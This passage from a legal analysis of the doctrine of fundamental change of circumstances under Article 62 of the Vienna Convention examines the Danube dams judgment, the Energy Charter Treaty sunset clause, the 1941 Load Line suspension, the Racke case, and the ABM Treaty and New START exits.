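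Binder also objects that the remedy is "all or nothing" because a successful plea ends or suspends the treaty, and the law provides no procedure for rewriting it. This slightly understates the value of suspension, which the drafters defended because it leaves the parties room to renegotiate, though Article 62 does not require them to do so.

The criticism is strongest on what happened after the judgment. The Court trusted the parties to negotiate but gave them little guidance, and Binder reports that they were still in stalemate twenty-five years later. This weakens the argument from adaptation clauses. If two neighbours could not agree in that time even with a binding judgment, the mere possibility of agreement is a weak reason for saying that Hungary's obligations had not changed.

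Paragraph 104 is also very short. When the Court considered necessity, it discussed the depth of the riverbed and the possibility of dumping gravel downstream of the dam. On changed circumstances, it gave no profit figures, and the only evidence it cited of what either government knew in 1977 was the treaty's own articles. It did not address two of the changes Hungary listed.

The Court would probably have reached the same result if it had given fuller reasons. In February 1989 Hungary signed a protocol to speed up the project, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that new knowledge or falling profits had by then destroyed the basis of the treaty. The protocol does not answer the political argument, because communist rule ended later that year. The Court's answer to that argument therefore rests on a couple of sentences of reasoning, which is not much for a change as large as the end of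 the Eastern bloc.

### Climate change and the Energy Charter Treaty

Lawyers have since argued over paragraph 104 in a dispute about fossil fuels. The Energy Charter Treaty, signed in December 1994, protects foreign investors in the energy sector and lets them take governments to arbitration. A party can leave on a year's notice. But under Article 47(3), the "sunset clause", the treaty protects existing investments for another twenty years (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Brexit 2.0 The United Kingdom Leaves the Energy Charter Treaty*, 2024).

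The clause had a sensible purpose. *A Moral Holiday*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, points out that energy projects take a long time to pay off and that protection which ended after twelve months would have done little to reassure investors. But the clause has become a problem for governments that want to close coal plants and oil fields. France, Germany and Poland gave notice in December 2022. The European Union's own withdrawal took effect at the end of June 2025 and, according to Mera Bueno (2026), in *Retirada, supervivencia y cambio climático*, automatically started the clause's twenty-year period. A state that left under Article 62 instead might escape the sunset clause along with the rest of the treaty.

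The Energy Charter Secretariat tried to discourage the idea in November 2022. In *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, it reminded governments that the plea is exceptional and quoted the "completely unforeseen" sentence. The quotation was relevant because the treaty's negotiators already knew about global warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, published its first report in 1990, and the treaty's preamble refers to the UN climate convention of 1992.

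Morgandi and Bartels admit that the argument is difficult but think it deserves to be taken seriously. They argue that the circumstance that changed was governments' belief in 1994 that they could keep using fossil fuels for the foreseeable future and control emissions by other means, such as greater efficiency. The 1990 report projected that carbon dioxide would reach 437 parts per million by 2025 if governments did little, and between 381 and 398 if they acted. Governments did act, but the level was 419 in 2023 and on course for about 424. According to one study they cite, an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C requires leaving 58 per cent of oil reserves and 89 per cent of coal reserves in the ground. Compensating the owners of these abandoned assets would cost far more than anyone expected in 1994, which Morgandi and Bartels argue radically transforms the obligation to protect investors.

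Morgandi and Bartels's figures also help the other side. A level of 424 lies within the range that the IPCC published four years before the treaty, so a court following the Danube judgment could say that the parties had this kind of change in view. The parties had not foreseen, however, how quickly they would need to abandon fossil fuels. As Morgandi and Bartels acknowledge, this makes their "circumstance" partly a forecast that turned out wrong, while Article 62 deals with circumstances existing when the parties concluded the treaty. The Danube judgment gives them some support, since the Court was willing to consider new environmental knowledge under Article 62 and did not object to knowledge being pleaded as a circumstance.

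Raza Ali makes a different argument in *VCLT’s Article 62*, a reply to the secretariat published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Ali concedes that the parties could foresee climate change but argues that they could not foresee investors using the treaty to deter climate laws. The first claim under the treaty came only in 2001. In 2021 two energy companies, Uniper and RWE, brought claims totalling more than €2 billion against the Netherlands over its phase-out of fossil fuels, though Uniper later withdrew its claim.

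This is a better candidate for an unforeseen change, but it is harder to show that it radically transformed the governments' obligations. They had promised investors protection and a right to arbitration, and that promise didn't change because companies used the right and made it expensive to keep. Ali could answer that the 1973 test is about the burden of the obligations, and that enough expensive claims amount to a different burden. But it is unclear how many claims would be enough, just as it is unclear how far the dam's profits would have had to fall.

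Ali also argues that the Danube ruling depended on the treaty's adaptation clauses. Citing a standard commentary on the Vienna Convention, Ali says a state must try such clauses first, but may turn to Article 62 if negotiations bring no agreement within a reasonable time. This makes sense as a rule for future cases, because otherwise a treaty partner could block the plea forever by refusing to agree. But the Court did not apply any such time limit to Hungary.

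Reform of the Energy Charter Treaty has also gone further than Ali expected. The parties formally adopted a modernised version in December 2024, according to the Veblen Institute's *Recent fossil fuel arbitration claims based on the ECT* (2025), which argues that it still falls short of the Paris climate agreement. The version agreed in 2022 allowed each party to choose whether to limit protection for fossil-fuel investments. An amendment takes effect only after three quarters of the members ratify it, so adoption alone does not release any party from its obligations. Even so, a government that rejected that option would find it harder to argue that the treaty could not be adapted.

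The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Ali, again following the commentary, puts it on the state claiming that the parties foresaw the change. That would fill the gap in Kolb's account and help any state pleading a change that the negotiating record does not mention. The Danube judgment gives this rule little support, because the Court drew its own conclusion from the treaty without asking Slovakia to prove what the two governments had foreseen.

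The secretariat has the better case on existing authority, though more because of what negotiators knew about the climate in 1994 than because of the word "completely". Mera Bueno, writing after the EU had left, still calls the Article 62 route problematic. Morgandi and Bartels add that even if the plea succeeded, a state injured by a violation before the exit would keep its claim. To use the treaty's own arbitration procedure, however, it would normally have to start the case before the exit took effect.

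## Two pleas that took effect, in 1941 and 1991

Iceland and Hungary both lost in court. Two other parties pleaded that wars they were not fighting had changed the circumstances of their treaties. Both stopped performing their obligations at once, and no court ordered them to resume. President Franklin Roosevelt suspended a convention on the loading of merchant ships in August 1941, and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, suspended trade concessions to Yugoslavia in November 1991.

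### Roosevelt and the load lines

A load line is a mark on a ship's hull that shows how deep the ship may sit in the water. The *International Convention Respecting Load Lines, 1930* barred merchant ships from leaving on an international voyage without a survey and the right marks. The limits varied with the sea area and the season, and officials in a foreign port could check that a ship had not loaded beyond its limit. The convention exempted warships but had no provision for wartime.

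The convention had provisions for governments that wanted a change. Article 20 allowed amendments if every party accepted them. Article 25 let a government leave on twelve months' notice once it had been a party for five years, as the United States had by 1941. A protocol also promised the United States a conference on loading oil tankers if it asked for one in the early years.

In 1941 the problem was again tankers. The United States had assigned some of its own to shuttle oil from Caribbean and Gulf ports to harbours north of Cape Hatteras, North Carolina, where British and other foreign ships collected it for Britain and its empire. Each tanker could carry more oil if it sat lower in the water.

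On 28 July, Acting Attorney General Francis Biddle advised Roosevelt that he could suspend the convention. *The Attorney General Invokes Rebus Sic Stantibus* (Briggs, 1942) quotes Biddle's central argument that a treaty no longer binds a state once the "basic conditions" behind it are essentially different. Biddle called suspension the "unquestioned right" of a state harmed by such a change. On 9 August, Roosevelt proclaimed that the convention no longer bound the United States "for the duration of the present emergency".

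The changed circumstance was the end of peacetime shipping. Biddle wrote that the conditions on which the convention depended were "in almost complete abeyance", according to *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (Yoo and Delahunty, 2001), a US Justice Department memorandum about a later arms treaty. Yoo and Delahunty add that the United States was still at peace, so Biddle could not argue that its own entry into war had suspended the convention.

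Two years earlier Roosevelt had suspended the London Naval Treaty of 1936, which limited warships. A clause in that treaty permitted suspension, and several other parties had already cited the war as a reason to stop observing it. The Load Line Convention had no such clause, so Biddle had to rely on the general doctrine.

### Biddle's opinion and its critics

Briggs checked Biddle's authorities and found that they did not support him. Biddle had quoted the British lawyer Sir John Fischer Williams but left out his conclusion that no state may use the doctrine to cancel or modify its obligations by its own declaration. The state needs the agreement of all the interested parties or the decision of a tribunal. Biddle had also cited the sixth edition of Oppenheim's *International Law*, a standard textbook, before it was published. The same section of the fifth edition did not support his claim.

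The word "unquestioned" is open to serious objection. In 1941 writers disagreed about whether a state could apply the doctrine unilaterally, and the powers had declared in London in 1871 that it could not.

Briggs also quoted a 1934 study by Chesney Hill, which said lawyers usually regarded the doctrine as a rule for ending treaties, not suspending them. This objection is weaker today because Article 62 expressly allows suspension, and the idea was already old in 1941. Yoo and Delahunty describe how Alexander Hamilton and Henry Knox advised President Washington in 1793 to consider suspending the alliance with France while the revolution there was unresolved, advice he did not take. Hamilton and Knox reasoned that if a state may renounce a treaty once a change proves permanent and harmful, it may also wait to see how the change turns out.

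It is harder to show that the war had changed the obligation itself. Suppose the convention let a tanker carry 10,000 tons of oil, and the crew could fit another 500 by ignoring the mark. The tanker had to leave those 500 tons behind in both 1930 and 1941. The oil had become far more valuable, but the promise was the same, and the Atlantic was no safer for an overloaded ship. Under the test that the ICJ applied to Iceland in 1973, the United States would have had to argue that wartime scarcity made the old limit an essentially different burden. That is arguable, but Biddle considered only whether the basic conditions had changed.

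Biddle's account of those conditions also had gaps. He counted sixteen maritime states under occupation, but Briggs could not work out which ones he meant. Since Biddle did not say that the occupiers were enemies, Briggs suggested that the number might include Iceland, Latvia or Egypt, or even colonies, which could not join the convention in their own names. In his proclamation, Roosevelt also complained of "partial and imperfect enforcement". If other parties were ignoring the load lines, that might have justified a response to their breach, but breach is a different ground and needs its own evidence.

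The United States could have left the convention lawfully without the plea by giving notice under Article 25, but it would have had to wait a year, until the summer of 1942. That was a long wait in wartime, and unanimous consent under Article 20 was hardly realistic when some of the parties were fighting each other. The plea was therefore not necessarily pointless, but all it achieved in law was to save the United States twelve months.

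Briggs also questioned the urgency. The convention covered only international voyages, so it never applied to a tanker sailing from Texas to New York, and the government had already relaxed its own load-line rules for coastal shipping. Briggs thought it far from clear whether the need came from conditions at home or from the policy of aiding Britain. In October 1941 the American office in charge of oil supplies announced that the British were returning forty tankers. The American decision to lend out tankers had therefore helped cause the shortage, though it did not breach the convention.

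### How the other parties reacted

The State Department announced that it had consulted the eight American republics in the convention (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay) and that all of them had agreed to the suspension. It had also exchanged telegrams with the ambassador in London. The first of these listed in the U.S. Department of State's *Suspension of the Load Line Convention for the duration of the emergency* is dated 10 July, more than two weeks before Biddle signed his opinion.

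These talks had practical value because port officials abroad could stop a tanker that sat too low in the water. An American suspension was therefore of limited use unless friendly ports accepted it. But as Briggs pointed out, eight consents fell short of the unanimity that Article 20 required, and neither Roosevelt nor Biddle claimed otherwise. Article 58 of the Vienna Convention now allows some of the parties to a treaty to suspend it among themselves, within limits. That would be a better legal description than Biddle's of what the United States and its neighbours did.

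Yoo and Delahunty mention no protest from any other party. They treat the episode as a precedent for the president's power under the US Constitution, which they think applies whether or not a suspension complies with international law. Their memorandum is therefore good evidence that the suspension happened but weak evidence that it was lawful.

The suspension proved temporary. After the war, President Truman revoked it in *Revocation Proclamation Suspending International Load Lines Convention*, declaring that it was "no longer necessary or desirable". Governments later wrote a suspension clause into a closely related treaty, the post-war convention on safety of life at sea. The text reproduced in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library lets a government that has suspended the convention end the suspension at any time, and requires it to give notice when it does. A government with such a clause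 does not need to invoke the general doctrine.

### A shipment of wine from Kosovo

The European Community and Yugoslavia signed their cooperation agreement in April 1980. Among other things, it lowered customs duties on Yugoslav wine up to a yearly quota, which was 545,000 hectolitres in 1991. The agreement had no expiry date, but either side could leave on six months' notice.

Fighting broke out in 1991 as Yugoslavia broke up. On 4 October the warring sides signed a ceasefire in The Hague, and the Community said it would end the agreement if they broke the ceasefire. They did, and on 11 November the Community's Council of ministers suspended the agreement with immediate effect. The lower duties stopped four days later. On 25 November the Council also used the ordinary exit clause, under which the agreement would have run until about the end of May 1992.

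A. Racke, a German wine importer, had stored wine from Kosovo in a customs warehouse. On 7 May 1992 it released the wine for sale and claimed the lower duty, but the customs office in Mainz demanded the full rate. Racke sued, and a German court ruled for the company only on wine that had arrived before the suspension.

On appeal, Germany's Federal Finance Court thought that the break-up and the war had changed the circumstances on which the agreement was based. But it doubted that these events had radically transformed the obligations, because the agreement was essentially economic. It referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Communities, which upheld the suspension in *A. Racke (External relations)* (1998).

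### How the European Court reasoned

The Vienna Convention bound only some of the member states and not the Community itself, so the European Court applied customary international law. It held that these rules bind the Community's institutions, and that an importer who claims rights under a trade agreement can use them to challenge the agreement's suspension. If the regulation suspending the agreement was invalid, the court said, the trade concessions would continue until the Community ended the agreement lawfully. The court rejected the Council's argument that even an unlawful suspension might lead only to damages and leave the agreement suspended.

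Racke had therefore won the right to argue the point, but the judges made the argument very hard to win. Because the rules were complex and some of their concepts imprecise, they would ask only whether the Council had made "manifest errors of assessment". Under that test, a court rejects a government's view only if it is obviously wrong, so in a doubtful case the government's view stands.

The vagueness that had worried the Dutch delegate in Vienna thus helped the party that wanted to leave. The judges quoted the ICJ's warning, then less than a year old, that the plea must remain exceptional. But they also gave the benefit of the doubt to the party making the plea, which makes it much easier to use.

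The judgment lists only two conditions: the circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. It does not address whether the parties had foreseen the break-up of Yugoslavia, although it quotes in full the part of Article 62 that requires the change to have been unforeseen.

To decide what had been an essential basis of the parties' consent, the judges looked at the agreement's stated purpose. The preamble referred to trade and welfare, and Article 1 to promoting "overall cooperation" and stronger relations between the parties. The judges said that peace in Yugoslavia and institutions able to carry out the agreement throughout the country were an essential condition of such a broad aim. The ICJ had used the same method in the Danube dams case but reached the opposite result, because a dam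 can produce electricity under any government, while cooperation with a whole country requires that country to function.

The reasoning on radical transformation is weaker. The Council had declared that the war was "a radical change in the conditions" under which the Community had made the agreement, but Article 62 requires a radical change in the *obligations*. The judges found no manifest error in the Council's statement and did not mention the difference. Racke argued that some trade with Yugoslavia had to go on and that the Community could still have granted the lower duties. The judges accepted this but answered that the rule does not require performance to be impossible, and that there was "no point" in preferences meant to stimulate trade while Yugoslavia was breaking up.

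That tests whether the promise still serves its purpose. In 1973 the ICJ had asked whether the promise had become a heavier burden, and charging a lower duty on wine was no more of a burden for the Community in 1991 than in 1980. The German judges had seen this problem, and the European Court did not really solve it.

The Community's later conduct is also hard to reconcile with the claim that preferences no longer served a purpose. On 2 December 1991 it restored broadly equivalent terms to Bosnia-Herzegovina, Croatia, Macedonia and Slovenia for certain products. Castillo de la Torre (2021) notes in a Spanish commentary on the case that a regulation of February 1992 continued these measures and extended them to wine. By then they covered Montenegro but not Serbia, and the customs office treated Racke's wine from Kosovo as Serbian. The suspension was therefore partly a sanction against those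 the Community blamed for the fighting. Its lawyers could fairly reply that it had made the treaty with a single Yugoslavia that no longer functioned. But a state could use the same plea to punish a treaty partner, and light review makes that hard to detect.

### Notice and Article 65

Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires a state to notify the other parties of its plea, with reasons, and normally to wait at least three months for objections. The Community did not properly do either, though its declarations in October had threatened to end the agreement if the ceasefire failed, which gave Yugoslavia about five weeks' warning.

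The European Court conceded that these declarations might not satisfy Article 65, but held that the article's "specific procedural requirements" are not part of customary law. Hungary and Slovakia had taken a broader view of custom before the ICJ a year earlier. The two positions are compatible if custom requires fair warning and good faith but sets no particular form or notice period. On that reading, a state outside the Convention must still give warning but need not wait three months. A state that has joined the Convention must follow Article 65 as written.

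### Did the court find a fundamental change?

Binder counts *Racke* as a successful plea, while Kolb says that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change since 1980. Both descriptions are defensible, because the European Court let the plea succeed without deciding for itself that every condition was met.

The judges themselves found, without qualification, that peace was an essential condition. On radical transformation, they said only that the Council did not appear to have made a manifest error. A finding of fundamental change requires both elements, and also that the change was not foreseen, so Kolb's statement holds. The European Court was also the Community's own court, reviewing a Community regulation that a private company had challenged, and Yugoslavia was not a party to the case.

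Summaries tend to omit this caution. Kokott and Hoffmeister, in *A. Racke GMBH & Co. v. Hauptzollamt Mainz*, report the court as holding that the Council had not acted contrary to customary international law. The judges ruled only that they had found nothing that affected the regulation's validity. A government that cites *Racke* as proof that war in a partner country satisfies Article 62 claims more than the judges decided.

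### Why these pleas took effect

Both governments could point to a major change that nobody disputed. In 1941 much of Europe was at war, and in 1991 the UN Security Council had called the crisis in Yugoslavia a threat to international peace. Iceland, by contrast, needed statistics about trawlers to show a change, and Hungary needed profit figures that it could not supply. But both governments still had to show that the change was relevant to the treaty. The Community had a good argument because its agreement was about relations with Yugoslavia, the country that was breaking up. Biddle's argument was weak because load lines are meant to keep ships from sinking, and ships still need that protection during a war.

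Suspension also made both pleas easier to accept. The American suspension left the convention in place for others and ended when the emergency had passed, which fits Hamilton's argument for waiting. The Community's suspension was closer to leaving the treaty, because formal notice of departure followed within two weeks. Both treaties already had an exit clause, so the other parties lost a notice period of six or twelve months rather than a permanent promise. Neither case is much evidence about a treaty that a state could not otherwise leave.

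The pleas probably took effect mainly because they met little opposition. American diplomats had secured the consent of eight parties before Roosevelt's plea was announced, and the judgment in *Racke* records no formal objection from Yugoslavia, whose government was losing control of the country. The only court challenge came from a wine merchant, and the judges did not require the Community to prove its case. If a treaty partner had taken either dispute to the ICJ, the judges would have had no reason to defer to the side that wanted to leave.

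## American and Russian exits from strategic arms treaties

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 under its withdrawal clause. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar clause. In February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty rather than withdrawing, claiming that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

### What the ABM Treaty banned

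The 1972 ABM Treaty deliberately kept both superpowers open to nuclear attack. A country that could shoot down most of its rival's missiles might strike first without fearing retaliation, and the rival would build more missiles to get through. Each side therefore agreed not to deploy a missile defence covering its whole territory. Each could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Article V also banned developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. The treaty had no end date.

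The negotiators expected the technology to change. Agreed Statement D, which accompanied the ABM Treaty, dealt with future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* show that it described these systems by function, as having components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars. If either side created one, the parties had to discuss specific limits on it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. An arms treaty can thus provide for an invention that nobody has made yet by describing what it would do, and this could include an AI system that weakens nuclear deterrence.

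In the 1980s Americans argued over how the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty applied to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield based partly in space. On the restrictive reading, Article V's ban on developing, testing or deploying space-based systems covered new technologies as well as old ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended a broad reading, under which the United States could develop and test systems that used technologies invented after 1972.

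On both readings, Agreed Statement D would have weakened a claim that lasers had changed the circumstances, because the parties had foreseen new kinds of missile defence and agreed on a procedure for them. They had also told the Commission to consider "possible changes in the strategic situation" and had to review the treaty every five years. The ICJ later counted similar clauses against Hungary's claim of changed circumstances.

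### Did the treaty die with the Soviet Union?

After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, some American lawyers and supporters of missile defence argued that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had lapsed, partly because a two-party treaty can't outlive one of its parties. They did not think Russia could simply take the Soviet Union's place, because several other new states now held parts of the territory the treaty had covered, including radar sites.

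The governments involved acted as if the treaty were still in force. According to an introduction published with the treaty text, they held numerous sessions of the Standing Consultative Commission after a review in October 1993 to work out who would succeed the Soviet Union as a party. These talks make more sense as an effort to settle who belonged to an existing treaty than as an attempt to revive one that had lapsed, though supporters of the lapse theory could reply that the talks would have been unnecessary if Russia had succeeded automatically.

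The other argument was that the end of the Cold War had removed the basis of the treaty. This is stronger than Hungary's argument about the end of socialism, because the ABM Treaty was about the Cold War rivalry itself. The parties wrote in the preamble that they wanted to curb the race in offensive nuclear arms. Yet both countries still had thousands of warheads in the 1990s, so the original reason for the treaty had weakened but not disappeared.

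Radical transformation would have been a harder condition to meet. The United States had the same obligation in 2001 as in 1972, which was not to build a nationwide defence. An American lawyer could have argued that the burden was different because the country now had to stay open to attack by several new rivals that might not fear retaliation, as well as by one that did. The United States never had to test this respectable argument.

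### The American exit of 2001

President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. Much of his speech, *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), sounded like a plea of changed circumstances. Bush said that the two countries had signed the treaty in a very different world and that one of them, the Soviet Union, no longer existed.

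The United States gave legal notice in more careful terms that day, in diplomatic notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The notes, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, mention the end of the Soviet Union but do not use it as a ground for leaving. The United States relied instead on Article XV(2), which let a party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The party had to state the events and give six months' notice.

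The United States said it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and some were prepared to use them against Americans. It also said that a number of states were developing long-range ballistic missiles. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

By giving six months' notice, the United States treated the treaty as still in force, since a treaty that had lapsed ten years earlier would have required no notice. The president also did not suspend parts of the treaty, an option that Yoo and Delahunty had defended at the Justice Department that year.

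Russia disagreed with the decision but accepted that the United States had the right to make it. *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 2001), circulated at the United Nations, contains a statement by President Vladimir Putin acknowledging that the treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances. Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome missile defences. Russia had refused an American proposal to leave the treaty together.

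The American reasons were open to question. Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that Putin found them "unconvincing" because neither terrorists nor rogue states had strategic missiles or were likely to get them. Joe Biden, then a senator, doubted that the threats met the treaty's test of supreme interests, but he also doubted that this "nice legal argument" could stop the president.

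Biden's second doubt was well founded. The clause applied if the departing state *decided* that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, so critics would have had to show something like bad faith, which a weak reason doesn't prove. The 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive missiles (reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) contain the same formula. The formula does not prevent every dispute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate.

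Kulaga (2019) argues in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?* that the United States left the ABM Treaty under its withdrawal clause alone. Some commentators also count the exit as a use of Article 62, but the evidence supports Kulaga. The American notes followed the wording of Article XV(2), and the United States waited the full six months.

### Russia suspends New START

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total (Johnson 2025, *Sealing Pandora's Box*). The treaty took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two countries used their single option to extend it, until 5 February 2026. Its "extraordinary events" clause allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, but it had no clause on suspension.

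To check the limits, each country could inspect sites on the other's territory eighteen times a year. They exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved weapons. By February 2023 they had completed 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account published for the American Society of International Law.

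The two countries had agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. In November it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission and then refused to set a new date. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia had broken the treaty on both counts.

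Putin announced the suspension on 21 February, and the Russian Foreign Ministry gave the legal reasons in a statement the same day. The suspension took effect a week later. The ministry said that the parties had committed themselves in the preamble to "indivisible security" and to building relations of trust and cooperation, but that the United States was now seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. It argued that the parties would not have signed the treaty without those principles, so this was "a fundamental change of circumstances".

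The ministry also accused the United States of material breach. Its main charge was that the Americans had taken more than 100 launchers and bombers out of the count by renaming them or converting them in ways Russia could not verify. It also complained that sanctions kept Russian inspectors out of the United States, and that Ukraine had, with American help, attacked Russian bases covered by the treaty.

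Russia nevertheless promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits until it expired and to continue announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It said it could reverse the suspension if the United States worked towards "general de-escalation".

It's not entirely clear which legal rule Russia invoked. Johnson writes that Russia relied partly on Article 62, while a Hoover Institution article says it did not invoke the Vienna Convention at all. Johnson's description is closer to the substance of the ministry's statement, which cites no article numbers but uses the Convention's terms for both changed circumstances and material breach.

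### The American reply and the end of the treaty

The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and said that Russia remained bound by the treaty. It denied each alleged breach. Bugos (2023) reports in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* that American officials said they had shown Russia the converted launchers and bombers, and that Russian inspectors had visas and usable air routes. They also said that the war in Ukraine did not excuse Russia from complying with the treaty.

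The United States then stopped meeting some of its own obligations, but on a different legal basis. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four measures: the United States stopped sending Russia the twice-yearly data, stopped sending the required notifications, refused to host inspectors, and withheld technical data from missile tests. It kept to the treaty's numerical limits.

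A countermeasure is a temporary refusal to perform an obligation, which the law of state responsibility allows in response to another state's breach. It leaves the treaty in force, and it must end once the other side complies. A valid suspension would have released both countries from their obligations, including the limits on warheads. The United States insisted that the treaty was still operating, so it could treat the limits on Russia as a legal duty, while Russia presented its observance of them as its own responsible choice.

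The United States could also have withdrawn by calling the suspension an extraordinary event. Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who had helped negotiate New START at the State Department, did not think the suspension jeopardized supreme American interests, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025). The United States stayed in the treaty.

The US State Department (2025) reported that Russia had continued to violate several provisions of New START during 2024. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits after it ended. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and that day the Russian Foreign Ministry said it had received no formal answer to the offer. According to TASS, the ministry considered neither country bound any longer by the treaty's obligations.

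The suspension had lasted almost three years. The Fordham International Law Journal's *Treaties in Limbo* argues that the Vienna Convention offers little guidance on such long suspensions, and calls for clearer limits on their length and on which obligations they may cover. Such limits would be useful, but they would not have settled this dispute, because the two governments disagreed about whether Russia could suspend the treaty at all.

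### Russia's plea under the five conditions

Russia is a party to the Vienna Convention, but the United States has only signed it (Lewis, 2023, *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech*). The Convention therefore did not apply between them as a treaty, and Russia's plea fell under customary law. Its conditions are much the same as the Convention's, although Russia could cite *Racke* to argue that it did not have to wait three months for objections.

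Relations between the United States and Russia changed greatly between 2010, when the two governments were trying to repair them, and 2023, when the United States was arming Ukraine, which Russia had invaded. But Russia has difficulty connecting that change to New START.

The argument started with the preamble, which was sensible because both the ICJ and the European Court had looked for the essential basis of consent in a treaty's stated purpose. But a preamble about *building* trust expresses a hope, and Article 62 concerns circumstances that existed when the treaty was concluded. Russia and the United States signed New START less than two years after Russia's war with Georgia had damaged their relations. The Soviet Union and the United States had also agreed on limits in 1972, when there was far less trust between them. New START's provision for eighteen inspections a year also suggests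 that the two countries did not fully trust each other.

Russia has more difficulty with Roberto Ago's test, which is whether the parties would have made the treaty even in the situation of 2023. The Foreign Ministry's own statement suggests that Russia still wanted much of the treaty. The ministry promised to keep the limits and said that the treaty's potential was "far from exhausted", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the treaty had lost its basis.

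Russia had also foreseen some of the changes. The ministry complained about American missile defences, and recalled that Russia had declared when it signed and ratified New START that the treaty could survive only if the United States did not expand them. On Kolb's reading of Article 62, that declaration is proof that Russia anticipated the change. NATO's nuclear sharing was hardly new, since by the ministry's own account it had gone on for decades. Russia also extended the treaty in 2021, seven years after it annexed Crimea and Western governments imposed sanctions, which makes it difficult for Russia to rely on changes that had happened by then.

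Russia has a better argument that the full-scale war was unforeseen. The treaty's withdrawal clause covers "extraordinary events" but names none, so Schwelb's distinction between specific and vague clauses helps Russia. A court that followed the Danube judgment might still find that two nuclear rivals who agreed to such a clause had foreseen a breakdown in relations.

The last condition, radical transformation, has to be applied to each obligation separately. The war did not change what it meant to keep no more than 1,550 warheads deployed, and Russia said it would continue to do so. Russia's case is strongest on inspections. Letting American inspectors into a bomber base is arguably a different obligation when, as Russia claimed, the United States is helping Ukraine attack that base. But the danger to the bases can't explain Russia's original refusal, because Russia had closed all its facilities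 to inspectors four months before Ukrainian drones first hit the bomber base at Engels in December 2022.

### Russia's own part in the change

Even a Russian plea that met all five conditions would probably have been barred, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and a state cannot invoke a change that it caused by breaching an obligation to another party.

In March 2022 the UN General Assembly deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine as aggression that violated the UN Charter. Under the Charter, Russia owes all other members, including the United States, a duty not to use force, and the ICJ has treated the ban on aggression as an obligation owed to every state. This weakens any argument that Russia owed the duty only to Ukraine, which was not a party to New START.

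The bar also requires a causal link. Most of Russia's "radically new security environment" consisted of sanctions, weapons for Ukraine and talk of strategic defeat, all of which were responses to the invasion. According to the Hoover article, Putin's stated reason for the crisis was a war "which he himself started". Russia would say that Western hostility came first and provoked the war. For that argument to succeed, Russia would have to show that the change it relied on would have happened without the invasion, but most of the events in its statement came after the invasion.

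Russia's earlier breaches of New START matter less here. Lawfare concludes that Russia violated the treaty by refusing inspections and postponing the meeting. These breaches weakened Russia's position generally but did not cause the war or the sanctions, so the case for the bar depends on the invasion.

The charge of material breach was a separate legal ground. If the United States had hidden weapons from the count, Article 60 would have allowed Russia to suspend the treaty regardless of events in Ukraine. But Russia needed to prove this, and American officials disputed its account of the conversions.

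### Vital interests

Before the Vienna Convention, many lawyers thought changed circumstances freed a state from a treaty if complying with it would threaten the state's survival or development. Kulaga traces this idea to Grotius, who thought a state could declare a treaty no longer binding if it began to lead to the state's ruin. The Austrian lawyer Georg Jellinek turned the idea into a right of self-preservation in 1880, and the German lawyer Erich Kaufmann developed it in 1911. In 1973, the ICJ called the idea the traditional view but did not apply it to Iceland.

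The vital-interests test is very demanding if read strictly. The British lawyer James Brierly thought in 1925 that changes large enough to threaten a state's existence were too rare to matter. The danger comes when each government judges for itself whether it meets the test. Hersch Lauterpacht, who later sat on the ICJ, observed in 1933 that self-preservation had obviously not been at stake when states had broken treaties citing changed circumstances.

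Kulaga argues that recent practice points back towards this older view, and gives four main examples:

- In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement with the United States on disposing of weapons-grade plutonium. It cited sanctions and NATO's military build-up as a fundamental change of circumstances.
- In 2017 Denmark passed a law that would let it set aside EU asylum procedures in a crisis. The government argued that a state may abandon a treaty if unforeseen changes make it a serious threat to the state's existence or welfare.
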